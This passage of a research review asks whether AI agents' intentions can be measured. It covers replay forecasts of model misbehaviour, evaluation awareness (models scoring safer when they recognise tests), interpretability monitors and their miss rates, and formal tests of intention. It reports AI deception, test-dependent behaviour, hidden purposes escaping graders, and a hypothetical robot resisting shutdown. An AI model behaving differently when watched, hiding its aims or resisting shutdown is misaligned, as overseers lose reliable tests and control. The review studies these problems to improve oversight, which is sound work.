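For GPT-5.4, replay had no advantage in average score over simply assuming that the model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, though it did better in 11 of 20 categories. Replay was more useful where misbehavior rates had changed, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. The team had also revised its forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4 was public but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

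Even so, this is close to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Calculator hacking is defined, its rate in ordinary use has been measured, and nobody had to invent a scenario to provoke it. The team also found that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have discovered it before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

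Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. If testers connect an unreleased agent to live systems, it may do the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools. The team worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, and asked a judge model to tell a real session from a simulated one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, a library of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

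The method also relies on the model's written reasoning, which the graders read along with the reply to decide whether the reply was deceptive. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on that reasoning accurately reflecting the model's intent. When they repeated the forecasts with a public set of conversations and hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour grew from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning may therefore matter less than they fear for the misbehaviour they counted, but the graders would not have counted an agent that hid its purpose well.

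### Actions too rare to sample

Replay can't find what doesn't occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Take a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance that a replay of one million conversations contains even one instance is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or a little under 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the team would have to replay about 30 million. Meanwhile, a product that handles a billion conversations would produce the failure about a hundred times.

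Detecting an unforeseen kind of misbehaviour takes more than one instance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search of real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, about 700,000 replies were enough to rule out new types more common than roughly one in 35,000, but rarer types could have gone undetected.

Testers can improve their odds of finding failures by sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. To do this, they need some idea of which conversations those are. The method also fails if a new model can do things that no earlier user could have asked for, because nothing in the old conversations would trigger that behavior.

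In war there are far fewer cases to test. An army can't replay a million comparable strikes, and one bad strike can kill a school full of children. Simulated strikes would add cases, but they will contain only the hazards that their writers thought of.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testers can overcome rarity, at least in principle, by running more tests. That doesn't work for evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents, aloud or silently, that it is being tested. Suppose an agent deletes files carelessly 1 percent of the time when a task looks like a test, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. It takes 99 percent of tests for tests, and also 5 percent of real jobs. Then:

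- careless deletions in testing: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%
- careless deletions in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The numbers are invented, but they show why a larger test wouldn't help. It would only give a more precise estimate of 1.09.

The figures of 99 and 5 percent are close to what OpenAI measured. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from each standard test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues had already objected to reading too much into such results. An image classifier that separates indoor from outdoor photographs can't necessarily detect whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model that can sort finished records might not use that distinction while it works.

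The team's other measure is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it comes from what the model wrote during the task. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real conversations.

Models vary in what they do with this information. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), researchers trained three open models on documents about the typical features of safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder text. The documents contained no test questions and no advice on how to behave. Two of the models then scored consistently safer. In a test of agents, one of them, Nemotron 49B, took harmful actions in 56.3 percent of runs before the training and 3.2 percent after it. The shift also appeared in answers that never mentioned a test. Nemotron also refused 12.3 percent of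 harmless requests, up from 4.5 percent, so the training may have made the models more cautious in general. The researchers didn't run a comparison in realistic conditions, which might have settled whether the models had become safer or only better at looking safe.

In other experiments, the appearance of a test made models less careful. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and found that outright refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical. The models were moderately good at spotting tests. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that steering models towards or away from awareness of a test changed how often they complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the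 change differed between models. The true rate of harm could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one, so a tester can't correct for the problem by marking every score down a little.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for live ones. Testing behaviour therefore works fairly well for a chatbot with millions of users, except for rare events. It works least well for the systems Maoz's argument started with, which act seldom, at high stakes, and in situations without much of a record to replay.

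### Keeping a log of an AI system's goals

If an agent acts differently in tests, something in its activations must differ too. That is a reason to look inside even for someone who cares only about behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers has described what a complete view would offer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes *thought logging*: a second system would take in the details of an AI system's computation and write down its goals, judgments and other attitudes as they occur. For the agent with the full disk, part of an ideal log might read:

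- Goal: free 400 gigabytes.
- Judgment (90 percent confident): deleting "old_runs" frees 400 gigabytes.
- Judgment (70 percent confident): no other copy of the measurements exists.
- Goal: delete "old_runs".

Such a log has to record whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that judges that a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

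Even from this log, an overseer could learn only that the agent expects the measurements to be lost, not whether that expectation influenced its choice of folder. In Maoz's example, a log could contain the goal of destroying the factory and the judgment that damage to the hospital will draw the fire crews away, without showing whether the damage is a means or a side effect. To find out, the overseer would need what Chalmers calls reason logging, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

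Chalmers also replies to the charge of category error, using the thermostat example from the LessWrong reply to support the opposite conclusion. A thermostat may have no desires, but it plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal of reaching another. Chalmers suggests defining "generalized" attitudes that require no mind and using them to explain what AI systems do. Someone who refuses to speak of a machine's intentions can still ask what state it is working towards. This avoids the dispute over minds, but it doesn't answer Friedman and Duede, because a log must still distinguish goals from passing possibilities, even if the goals aren't called intentions.

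When Chalmers reviewed the available methods in early 2025, all fell well short. Researchers could edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advise tourists to fly there, but the edited model did not name the tower when asked about towers in Rome. Probes needed labelled examples for each proposition. They worked for something like beliefs, but not obviously for goals. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of separate features, found concepts more readily than whole propositions. Written reasoning came in sentences, but it was often unfaithful and incomplete. Chalmers expected the project to take decades.

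### Using what can be read now

Newer methods produce sentences directly from activations. Anthropic's interpretability team trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and traced the model's unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so a recurring theme deserves more trust than a single specific claim. Producing them also takes a lot of compute, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens to describe one activation. An auditor can use the descriptions to form hypotheses but needs another method to confirm them.

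Some researchers have chosen to work on partial methods. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team had stopped aiming for near-complete understanding. It now judges its methods by their performance on measurable tasks related to the safety of current models. The decision is some evidence that a full reading is a long way off, but it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, because the team was choosing where its work would be most useful.

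A monitor built on partial readings could be useful even if it often made mistakes. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the rest. It raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the monitor were the only safeguard and blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about 125 harmless actions for each harmful one and let 20 harmful actions through. It works much better as a filter for reviewers, who can check only the flagged actions, about 1 percent of the total, and still see 80 percent of the harmful ones. This use does not require knowing whether the monitor detects intentions, provided that its error rates are known and stay the same in use.

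The second answer depends on the first because developers need tests to measure those error rates. They can count a monitor's misses only if they have another way to find out which actions were harmful or which purposes were hidden. They can plant a hidden purpose in a model and see whether the monitor reports it, but a planted purpose may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. A monitor could also have low error rates on common mistakes and miss the rare plan that Maoz worries about, for the same reason that a replay of a million conversations would miss it.

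Maoz could object that a partial reading still leaves the operator approving something they don't understand. That seems right about the individual strike. If a monitor finds nothing alarming in the plan to hit the munitions store, the operator learns only that the hospital is somewhat less likely to have a hidden role in the plan. Whether that is enough depends on how often the monitor misses hidden roles like this and on what else the operator can check. People accept such safeguards in other fields. Airports, for example, use scanners that miss some weapons, but combine them with other checks.

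### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about words, but a good deal of it turns on questions that experiments or records could answer:

- Do AI agents have goals that stay the same from one situation to the next? Maoz's programme needs something of the kind to find. The LessWrong reply expects only statistical regularities.
- When agents do serious harm, how often is the cause bad data or a misread instruction, as at Minab, and how often is it a plan that the overseer would have rejected?
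- How well does an agent's behaviour in tests predict what it does in use, when it has real tools and the harmful action is rarer than one in 200,000?
- How many harmful actions can internal readings reveal that tests, commands and written reasoning all miss, and with how many false alarms?
- Can a reading reach someone, or something, able to stop the action in time?

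## Do AI agents have intentions that can be defined and measured?

Philosophers who have looked in language models for the intentions that Maoz wants to read report a partial match with human intentions. Some computer scientists instead define intention by what an agent would do if its circumstances changed. Testers can try to find this out without settling whether the agent has a mind.

### Beliefs, desires and plans in a language model

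In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein assess whether a system has beliefs, desires and intentions by looking for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.

They think language models clearly represent the world. Part of their evidence is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent, so the model had apparently learned to represent the board from the moves alone.

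Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether AI agents have stable dispositions to act. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break an objective into parts, run tests, try again when a plan fails, and often write a list of steps and then follow it. But Goldstein and Levinstein have doubts. The user supplies the agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training seems to produce a mix of tendencies with no clear order among them. Their most serious doubt is that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by whatever means are available.

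The objection that AI agents lack intentions because their goals come from people seems weak. A soldier who intends to hold a bridge may have got the goal from an officer, and Bratman's account depends on what a plan does in someone's thinking, not on who suggested it. Only some agents start each session without memory of earlier ones. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes an agent, Clawdbot, that keeps its memory between sessions.

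Instability is harder to dismiss. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a model asked for poetry on Monday and chess on Tuesday would in effect be two agents. That would suit a person approving an action, who only needs to know what the agent intends in the current session, but it would also mean that tests run in other sessions were tests of other agents. Alternatively, they suggest, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that produces all the different outputs, and might not always say what it believes. That should worry an overseer more than mere inconsistency.

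Opinion has shifted as the systems have changed. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner judged that language models couldn't plan long-term, and so probably lacked nested intentions, such as a professor's intention to explain an objection as part of teaching a class. Coding agents have since weakened the case that models can't plan long-term, but it is still disputed whether anything in these agents is sustained enough to be an intention.

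### States that resemble intentions

Iwan Williams starts from a list of features that philosophers associate with intentions, much as Maoz proposed. He describes five on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*). An intention directs behaviour, whereas a belief is supposed to match how things already are. It can concern the next second or a retirement decades away, and it can be as exact as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job. It also involves commitment to one course of action and plays a role in planning, two features that come from Bratman's account.

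Williams then compares two kinds of internal state with this list. One is the function vector, a pattern of activations that represents a task. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a model answers "down". Todd and colleagues extracted the pattern for giving opposites. When they inserted it into a model given only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

The other kind is the output feature, which pushes a model towards a particular word. Examples are the rhyme words that a model represents before it writes a line. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude, a feature for "rabbit" also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

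Both kinds of state do fairly well on range in time, abstraction and planning. They do worst on commitment, since competing rhyme words can stay active together. Williams also questions whether they direct behaviour in the full sense, which would require that they exist because they direct behaviour, just as animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. A model trained only to predict existing text wasn't producing its own text during training, so a state that now pushes it towards an output might be a by-product of learning to predict. The case is better for models whose later training rewarded what they wrote.

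These states also span only a word or a line of verse, while an agent clearing a disk may need dozens of tool calls. An agent's longest-lasting plan may be a to-do list it wrote for itself and rereads at every step. If so, some of its commitment is in the text, and searching only the activations at one moment could miss it.

### Intention as a useful shorthand

People readily attribute purposes, even to moving shapes. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched triangles and circles move and described what they saw as pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent language produces the same effect more strongly. They find no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them, but they accept "as-if" descriptions where these help.

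Freire and colleagues model such descriptions on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its code. They treat this as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program really is. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, list Dennett among the interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. These two readings could lead people who agree on every other fact about an agent to disagree about whether it has intentions.

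Whether AI agents really have intentions or only act as if they do makes little difference to an overseer, because even an as-if description can be false. If a chess program regularly leaves its queen under attack for no gain, it is wrong to say that the program wants to protect the queen. Someone who treats all talk of machine intentions as shorthand still needs a way to tell when the shorthand is accurate.

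### Intention as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts, the kind that answers Anscombe's question "Why?" The definition starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if an alternative action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

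In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect. The law often counts near-certain side effects as intended too, but Ward and colleagues' definition excludes them. Under their definition, an agent also intends the means to its goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and it intends to resist being switched off if it does so in order to deliver the coffee.

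This first version needs three repairs:

- The comparison has to use the agent's own beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death.
- An agent may need several reasons together. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and any one of these alone would not be enough. The definition therefore considers sets of outcomes, and it requires that nothing can be left out of the set. That excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.
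- Chance can bring about what an agent wanted. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine wanders in by luck, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. The definition therefore specifies the settings, or ways that chance could turn out, in which the agent intends the outcome.

To make this exact, Ward and colleagues use a diagram of cause and effect that contains the agent's decision, the chance events and the agent's utility, a number for how well things go by the agent's standards. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, and π′ an alternative it could have followed. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W the settings in which they are guaranteed. The central condition is

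EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π)

where EU is expected utility according to the agent's beliefs. The agent intends an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to such a set Y, the setting is one of those in W where it is fixed, and removing anything from Y or W would make the condition false.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. Checking for such a path is therefore a quick way to rule out some intentions.

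### The drone again

With the invented figures used earlier, Maoz's system destroys the factory with probability 0.92 by striking the munitions store, since the damaged hospital draws the fire crews away. Suppose the system could have attacked the factory's assembly hall instead. That strike destroys the factory outright 70 percent of the time. Otherwise it starts a fire, which finishes the job one time in three if the crews come and with probability 0.8 if they don't. These figures are invented too. Then:

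- store, with the crews drawn to the hospital: 0.92, as before
- hall, with the crews at the factory: 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80
- hall, with the crews diverted anyway: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94

The system's only goal is to destroy the factory, so it chooses the store, which scores 0.92 against 0.80 for the hall. If the crews were guaranteed to be elsewhere whichever target it picked, the hall's score would rise to 0.94 and the system would switch. Because 0.94 is at least as high as the store's original 0.92, the condition holds, and the system intended to divert the crews. It also intended the damage to the hospital, because in its model that damage draws the crews away.

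For comparison, suppose the explosion at the store also shatters a greenhouse. The broken glass is a side effect, because guaranteeing it in either case leaves the hall at 0.80, and 0.92 ≤ 0.80 is false. Moving the greenhouse out of range or adding ten more doesn't change the choice either.

If the crews respond to a burning hospital regardless of how many people are hurt, then guaranteeing the injuries while leaving the building intact would not help a strike on the hall. The definition therefore counts the damage as intended and the children's injuries as a side effect, which few people would accept as an excuse. This is the problem of closeness again, and the formula doesn't solve it because the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides up the outcomes.

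The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. If the hall had only a 0.90 chance of success with the crews diverted, the system would still choose the store, and this comparison wouldn't reveal the intention. A better alternative would be a strike on the same store that spares the hospital. Its chance of success is 0.68, or 0.92 if the crews are diverted anyway, the same as the original plan's. The definition needs a list of alternatives, and whoever applies it has to think of ones that would reveal the intention.

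### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

An engineer could do this arithmetic for a planner that stores its probabilities and utilities in readable form. Language models don't, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent takes the best available action whatever outcome the tester guarantees, and chooses one action over another only when it is strictly better.

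They first apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put it in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, the agent's reason for running there. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

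Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and it stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana".

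Another case shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence that named the explosive in English and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the added sentence named it, or that the sentence may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence gave the model new information as well as guaranteeing an outcome.

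These demonstrations used single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the conditions of their proof. The method is still useful for planning tests. To examine the agent with the full disk, a tester could copy the machine, attach an empty drive and tell the agent about it. If the agent still deletes "old_runs", it wasn't acting only to free space. In a second copy, the tester could remove the logs before the agent acts. If it then picks another folder of the same size, the logs were probably part of its reason.

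### Scoring goals from a record of behaviour

Other measures use a record of what an agent has done. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores an agent by how well a supposed utility function predicts its choices. Suppose the disk agent can delete any of four folders, so a random guess gives each a probability of 0.25. If the hypothesis that the agent wants free space gives "old_runs" a probability of 0.8, and the agent deletes it, the hypothesis gains log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits, over guessing. The higher the average gain over many choices, the better the hypothesis describes the agent, and a score of zero means it predicts no better than guessing.

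To build an intention-aware policy graph, an observer sorts the situations an agent meets into a limited number of states, then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and what happens next. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes how to use the graph to calculate the agent's intention to fulfil a desire, which is the total probability of all the paths from the present state that end in its fulfilment. Montese's group has applied the method to self-driving cars, using data from real driving scenes. The method can be used to explain, for example, that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision and stopping served that intention.

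Montese points out that this score mixes what the agent is trying to do with how easy it is. Suppose a car signals to change lanes 90 percent of the time and, if a gap appears, moves over 80 percent of the time. If gaps appear half the time, its intention score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. On an empty road, where there is always a gap, the score is 0.72, even though the car signals and moves over at the same rates. Montese proposes comparing the score with the highest the agent could reach by doing everything it could to fulfil the desire. That maximum is 0.5 in traffic and 1 on the empty road, so the car reaches 72 percent of it in both cases.

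That correction doesn't separate means from side effects. A strike on the munitions store might always divert the fire crews and always break the greenhouse. If an observer listed both effects as possible desires, both would get the same score.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action* (2026), don't ask an observer to supply any goals. They take five features of intentional action from neuroscience and give each a measure from information theory:

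- *Conflict* is how uncertain the next action remains when the observer knows the current events.
- *Control* is how far the agent acts against events that made its action less likely.
- *Memory* is how much its past actions reveal about the next one.
- *Endogeny* is high when no single event does much to predict the next action.
- *Complexity* is what events reveal together but not separately. With a stairwell light that has two switches, for instance, neither switch alone shows whether the light is on, but the pair does.

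To illustrate control, suppose an agent deletes a folder in half of all comparable situations, but in only one in eight when a file inside is marked "do not remove". If it deletes the folder despite the marking, the marking contributes log₂(0.125/0.5) = −2 bits. The measure counts this as two bits of resistance to distraction, whereas an overseer would say the agent ignored a warning.

Pandžić and colleagues require all five features because no single one is enough. For example, an agent stuck in a loop, alternating between two commands that both return the same error, would score well on conflict, memory and endogeny but zero on control and complexity. The researchers expect agents that plan ahead to score higher on most of the features than agents that react or act at random, but they haven't yet tested this. Their measures also reveal little about an action's purpose, since they describe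 their approach as asking "how?" in place of Anscombe's "why?". A perfect score for the deletion would show that it was deliberate, but not whether the agent's aim was to free space or to get rid of the logs.

Chiappetta and Mahari want a number that regulators and companies can use. Evaluators would give a system tasks, some with interruptions, and score it from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), temporal commitment and coherence. The average score would determine the system's level, also from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. In their invented example, an assistant that drafts contracts averages about 3.0, and they recommend that a lawyer approve the key clauses in its drafts. Developers could deliberately lower a system's score, for instance by limiting its memory.

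The scale is a proposal that nobody has validated, and its average can hide important differences between systems. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it at the same level as a system that scores 3 on everything. The first system, which is persistent but can't foresee consequences, is surely the more dangerous of the two if given access to a delete command. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards.

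Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, uses "intention" more broadly still, to mean the rich internal state that a model reduces to a single sequence of words. The paper proposes three measures of this state, including its entropy and its effective number of dimensions. Someone with access to the model's activations could compute these before the model writes anything, but knowing the number of dimensions wouldn't be enough to identify the model's purpose.

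### What the measures can settle before an action

The measures differ in what they require and in when an overseer could have the result.

| Measure | Data needed | Available before the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural test | Reruns of the agent with chosen outcomes guaranteed | Yes, if testers can copy the situation and the action can wait |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A record of choices, a model of the environment and a candidate utility function | Only as an estimate from earlier choices |
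| Policy graphs, as Montese describes them | Many observed runs, a limited set of states and a list of possible desires | Yes, for a state already in the graph |
| Pandžić and colleagues | A long record of events and actions from a stable environment | Only for earlier behaviour, since control depends on the action taken |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Scores from a set of evaluation tasks | Yes, but for the system in general and not for one action |

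Methods that rely on records are hard to apply to coding agents. A coding agent's state includes all the text it has processed, so it may never be in the same state twice, whereas a car at a junction has a manageable number of possible states. Montese also doubts whether policy graphs can give reliable explanations for agents that contain language models.

Even a long record of behaviour can fit several goals. While the coin in CoinRun stayed at the right-hand end, an agent that wanted coins would have behaved identically to one that wanted to reach the end, however many games it played. The same problem arises with the disk agent, because the hypothesis that it wants to remove its logs could also give "old_runs" a probability of 0.8 and score the same 1.7 bits. Moving the coin separated the two goals in CoinRun. This favours Ward and colleagues' test over methods that only observe, provided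 that the tester thinks of the rival goal and the agent doesn't treat the altered situation as a test.

An agent's failure to do something is also ambiguous, because the agent may be either unwilling or unable to do it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that an agent's performance in reaching a goal on a grid depended on how hard the route was, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was pursuing the goal weakly. Ward and colleagues' test has the same weakness. If the disk agent doesn't notice the empty drive, it will keep deleting, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying to gain space. The tester can reduce this risk by first checking that the agent can use the drive when told to, then testing whether it chooses to.

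None of the measures in the table requires a claim about minds. Ward and colleagues' first definition refers to an agent's beliefs and utilities, but their behavioural test would apply to a thermostat. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if a second heater keeps the room warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm when it turns the boiler on. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

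## Do the methods used on human intentions carry over to AI?

Neuroscientists record brain activity before a movement and look for signs that the movement is coming. They can't rerun a person's decision with one outcome guaranteed, as Ward and colleagues could with GPT-4. Maoz did brain-recording experiments before he turned to AI, and he wants to adapt their methods. Most of these experiments study tiny actions such as pressing a button, which are useful because researchers can time them to within milliseconds.

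### Predicting a movement

The best-known experiment compared brain activity with the moment people become aware of wanting to move. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) reported data from five students. The students watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements.

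On average, the students placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. In the sessions where they recalled no planning, the readiness potential began roughly 350 milliseconds before the urge. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act unconsciously. But they could only measure the signal by averaging 40 movements, so no one could have used it to predict a particular one. The students also misjudged when they moved, placing the movement about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

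In a later experiment, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) tried to predict whether people would press a left or a right button. Participants chose freely while a scanner measured changes in their blood oxygen and a stream of letters served as the clock. The researchers analysed the results of 12 people and trained a classifier to tell upcoming left presses from right ones, much as AI researchers train a probe. Activity at the very front of the brain carried some information about the choice 7 seconds before the time people reported deciding, or up to 10 seconds allowing for the scanner's lag.

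The accuracy was low, at most about 60 percent in the early regions, where guessing gives 50. Knowing an even choice between two buttons takes one bit of information, and a prediction that is right 60 percent of the time supplies

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits.

That could easily be a slight leaning towards one button and not yet a decision. Soon and colleagues could also predict *when* people would press, about 5 seconds ahead, but mostly from other regions further back in the frontal lobe. Someone who looked for the intention in only one place would have missed either the choice of button or the timing.

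Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, got much closer to predicting individual movements. They recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key at will. One neuron's firing rate began to rise about 700 milliseconds before the patient's reported urge to press the key, from 4 spikes a second to a peak of 12.

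Fried and colleagues pooled 256 neurons from several patients, as if they belonged to one brain. The neurons were in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. Using them, a classifier could distinguish activity 700 milliseconds before the urge to press a key from an earlier baseline more than 80 percent of the time. In a single session with 37 units recorded together, the accuracy was 73 percent 500 milliseconds before the urge. Fried and colleagues also used pooled neurons to estimate when each urge would occur. The estimates were early by 152 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds, so many of them missed by more than the interval between urge and key press.

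### How late a person can still stop

If brain activity reveals a movement in advance, the person might still be able to cancel it. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a game described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the Berlin group's work. Ten people won a point for pressing a floor button with a foot while a light was green and lost a point for pressing it while the light was red. A computer analysed their brain signals and tried to turn the light red before they pressed.

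In about a third of trials, the computer failed to react and the player won. In about 20 percent the player pressed too late, and in about 15 percent the player's calf muscle became active but the player stopped before pressing. The rest are ambiguous. The light turned red and nothing happened, so either the player had cancelled a movement early or the computer had raised a false alarm.

To find out, the researchers had the computer record its prediction without turning the light red in 40 percent of trials. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When the light turned red that early, people hardly ever moved, so the early warnings seem to have stopped them. A second brain signal of preparation, separate from the readiness potential, also appeared in the ambiguous trials, so at least some of them were real cancellations.

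The group put the point of no return, after which people could no longer avoid starting to move, at about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who interrupted people with a signal instead of playing against them, had put it at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*. The point probably varies between movements, and in a single trial it may be impossible to tell whether it has passed, according to the Berlin review. The review advises against using predictions like these to trigger critical actions, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

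Holding back can be predictable too. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between responding quickly and pausing, and found that earlier brain activity predicted their choice. So signs that someone is preparing to act aren't enough to forecast the action, because the person may be about to stop.

Maoz has since built a similar real-time system with electrodes inside the motor cortex, the area that drives movements. In the talk mentioned earlier, he said he could decode a commitment to act roughly 250 milliseconds before movement, though the talk's abstract gives no accuracy figure. If the Berlin limit applied here, a warning would arrive about 50 milliseconds before it was too late to stop the movement. By then the participants reported already knowing what they had decided, so only an onlooker could learn the decision from the system.

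Two of Maoz's other findings matter for AI. A decoder trained on one task also worked on another, even though the force of people's presses and the course of their neural activity differed between the two. That is encouraging for training a probe on one kind of task and using it on another. Participants also could do little to change their motor-cortex activity, even when changing it would have helped them win. *Suppress Me if You Can* reports the same for the readiness potential. People saw its size after every movement and tried to make it smaller, but failed. A monitor would be far more useful if models were equally unable to hide what it reads. These experiments can't show that they are, because training can change any part of a network, whereas a few hours of practice leave most of a brain unchanged.

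### Noise that looks like a decision

For decades, many researchers took the start of the readiness potential to be an unconscious decision. In 2012 Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation. They proposed that when someone has agreed to move at no particular time, random fluctuations in brain activity add up until they cross a threshold, and the crossing sets off the movement. In its basic form, the model updates a level of activity *x* in small time steps:

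x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − kx)Δt + c√Δt · ξ

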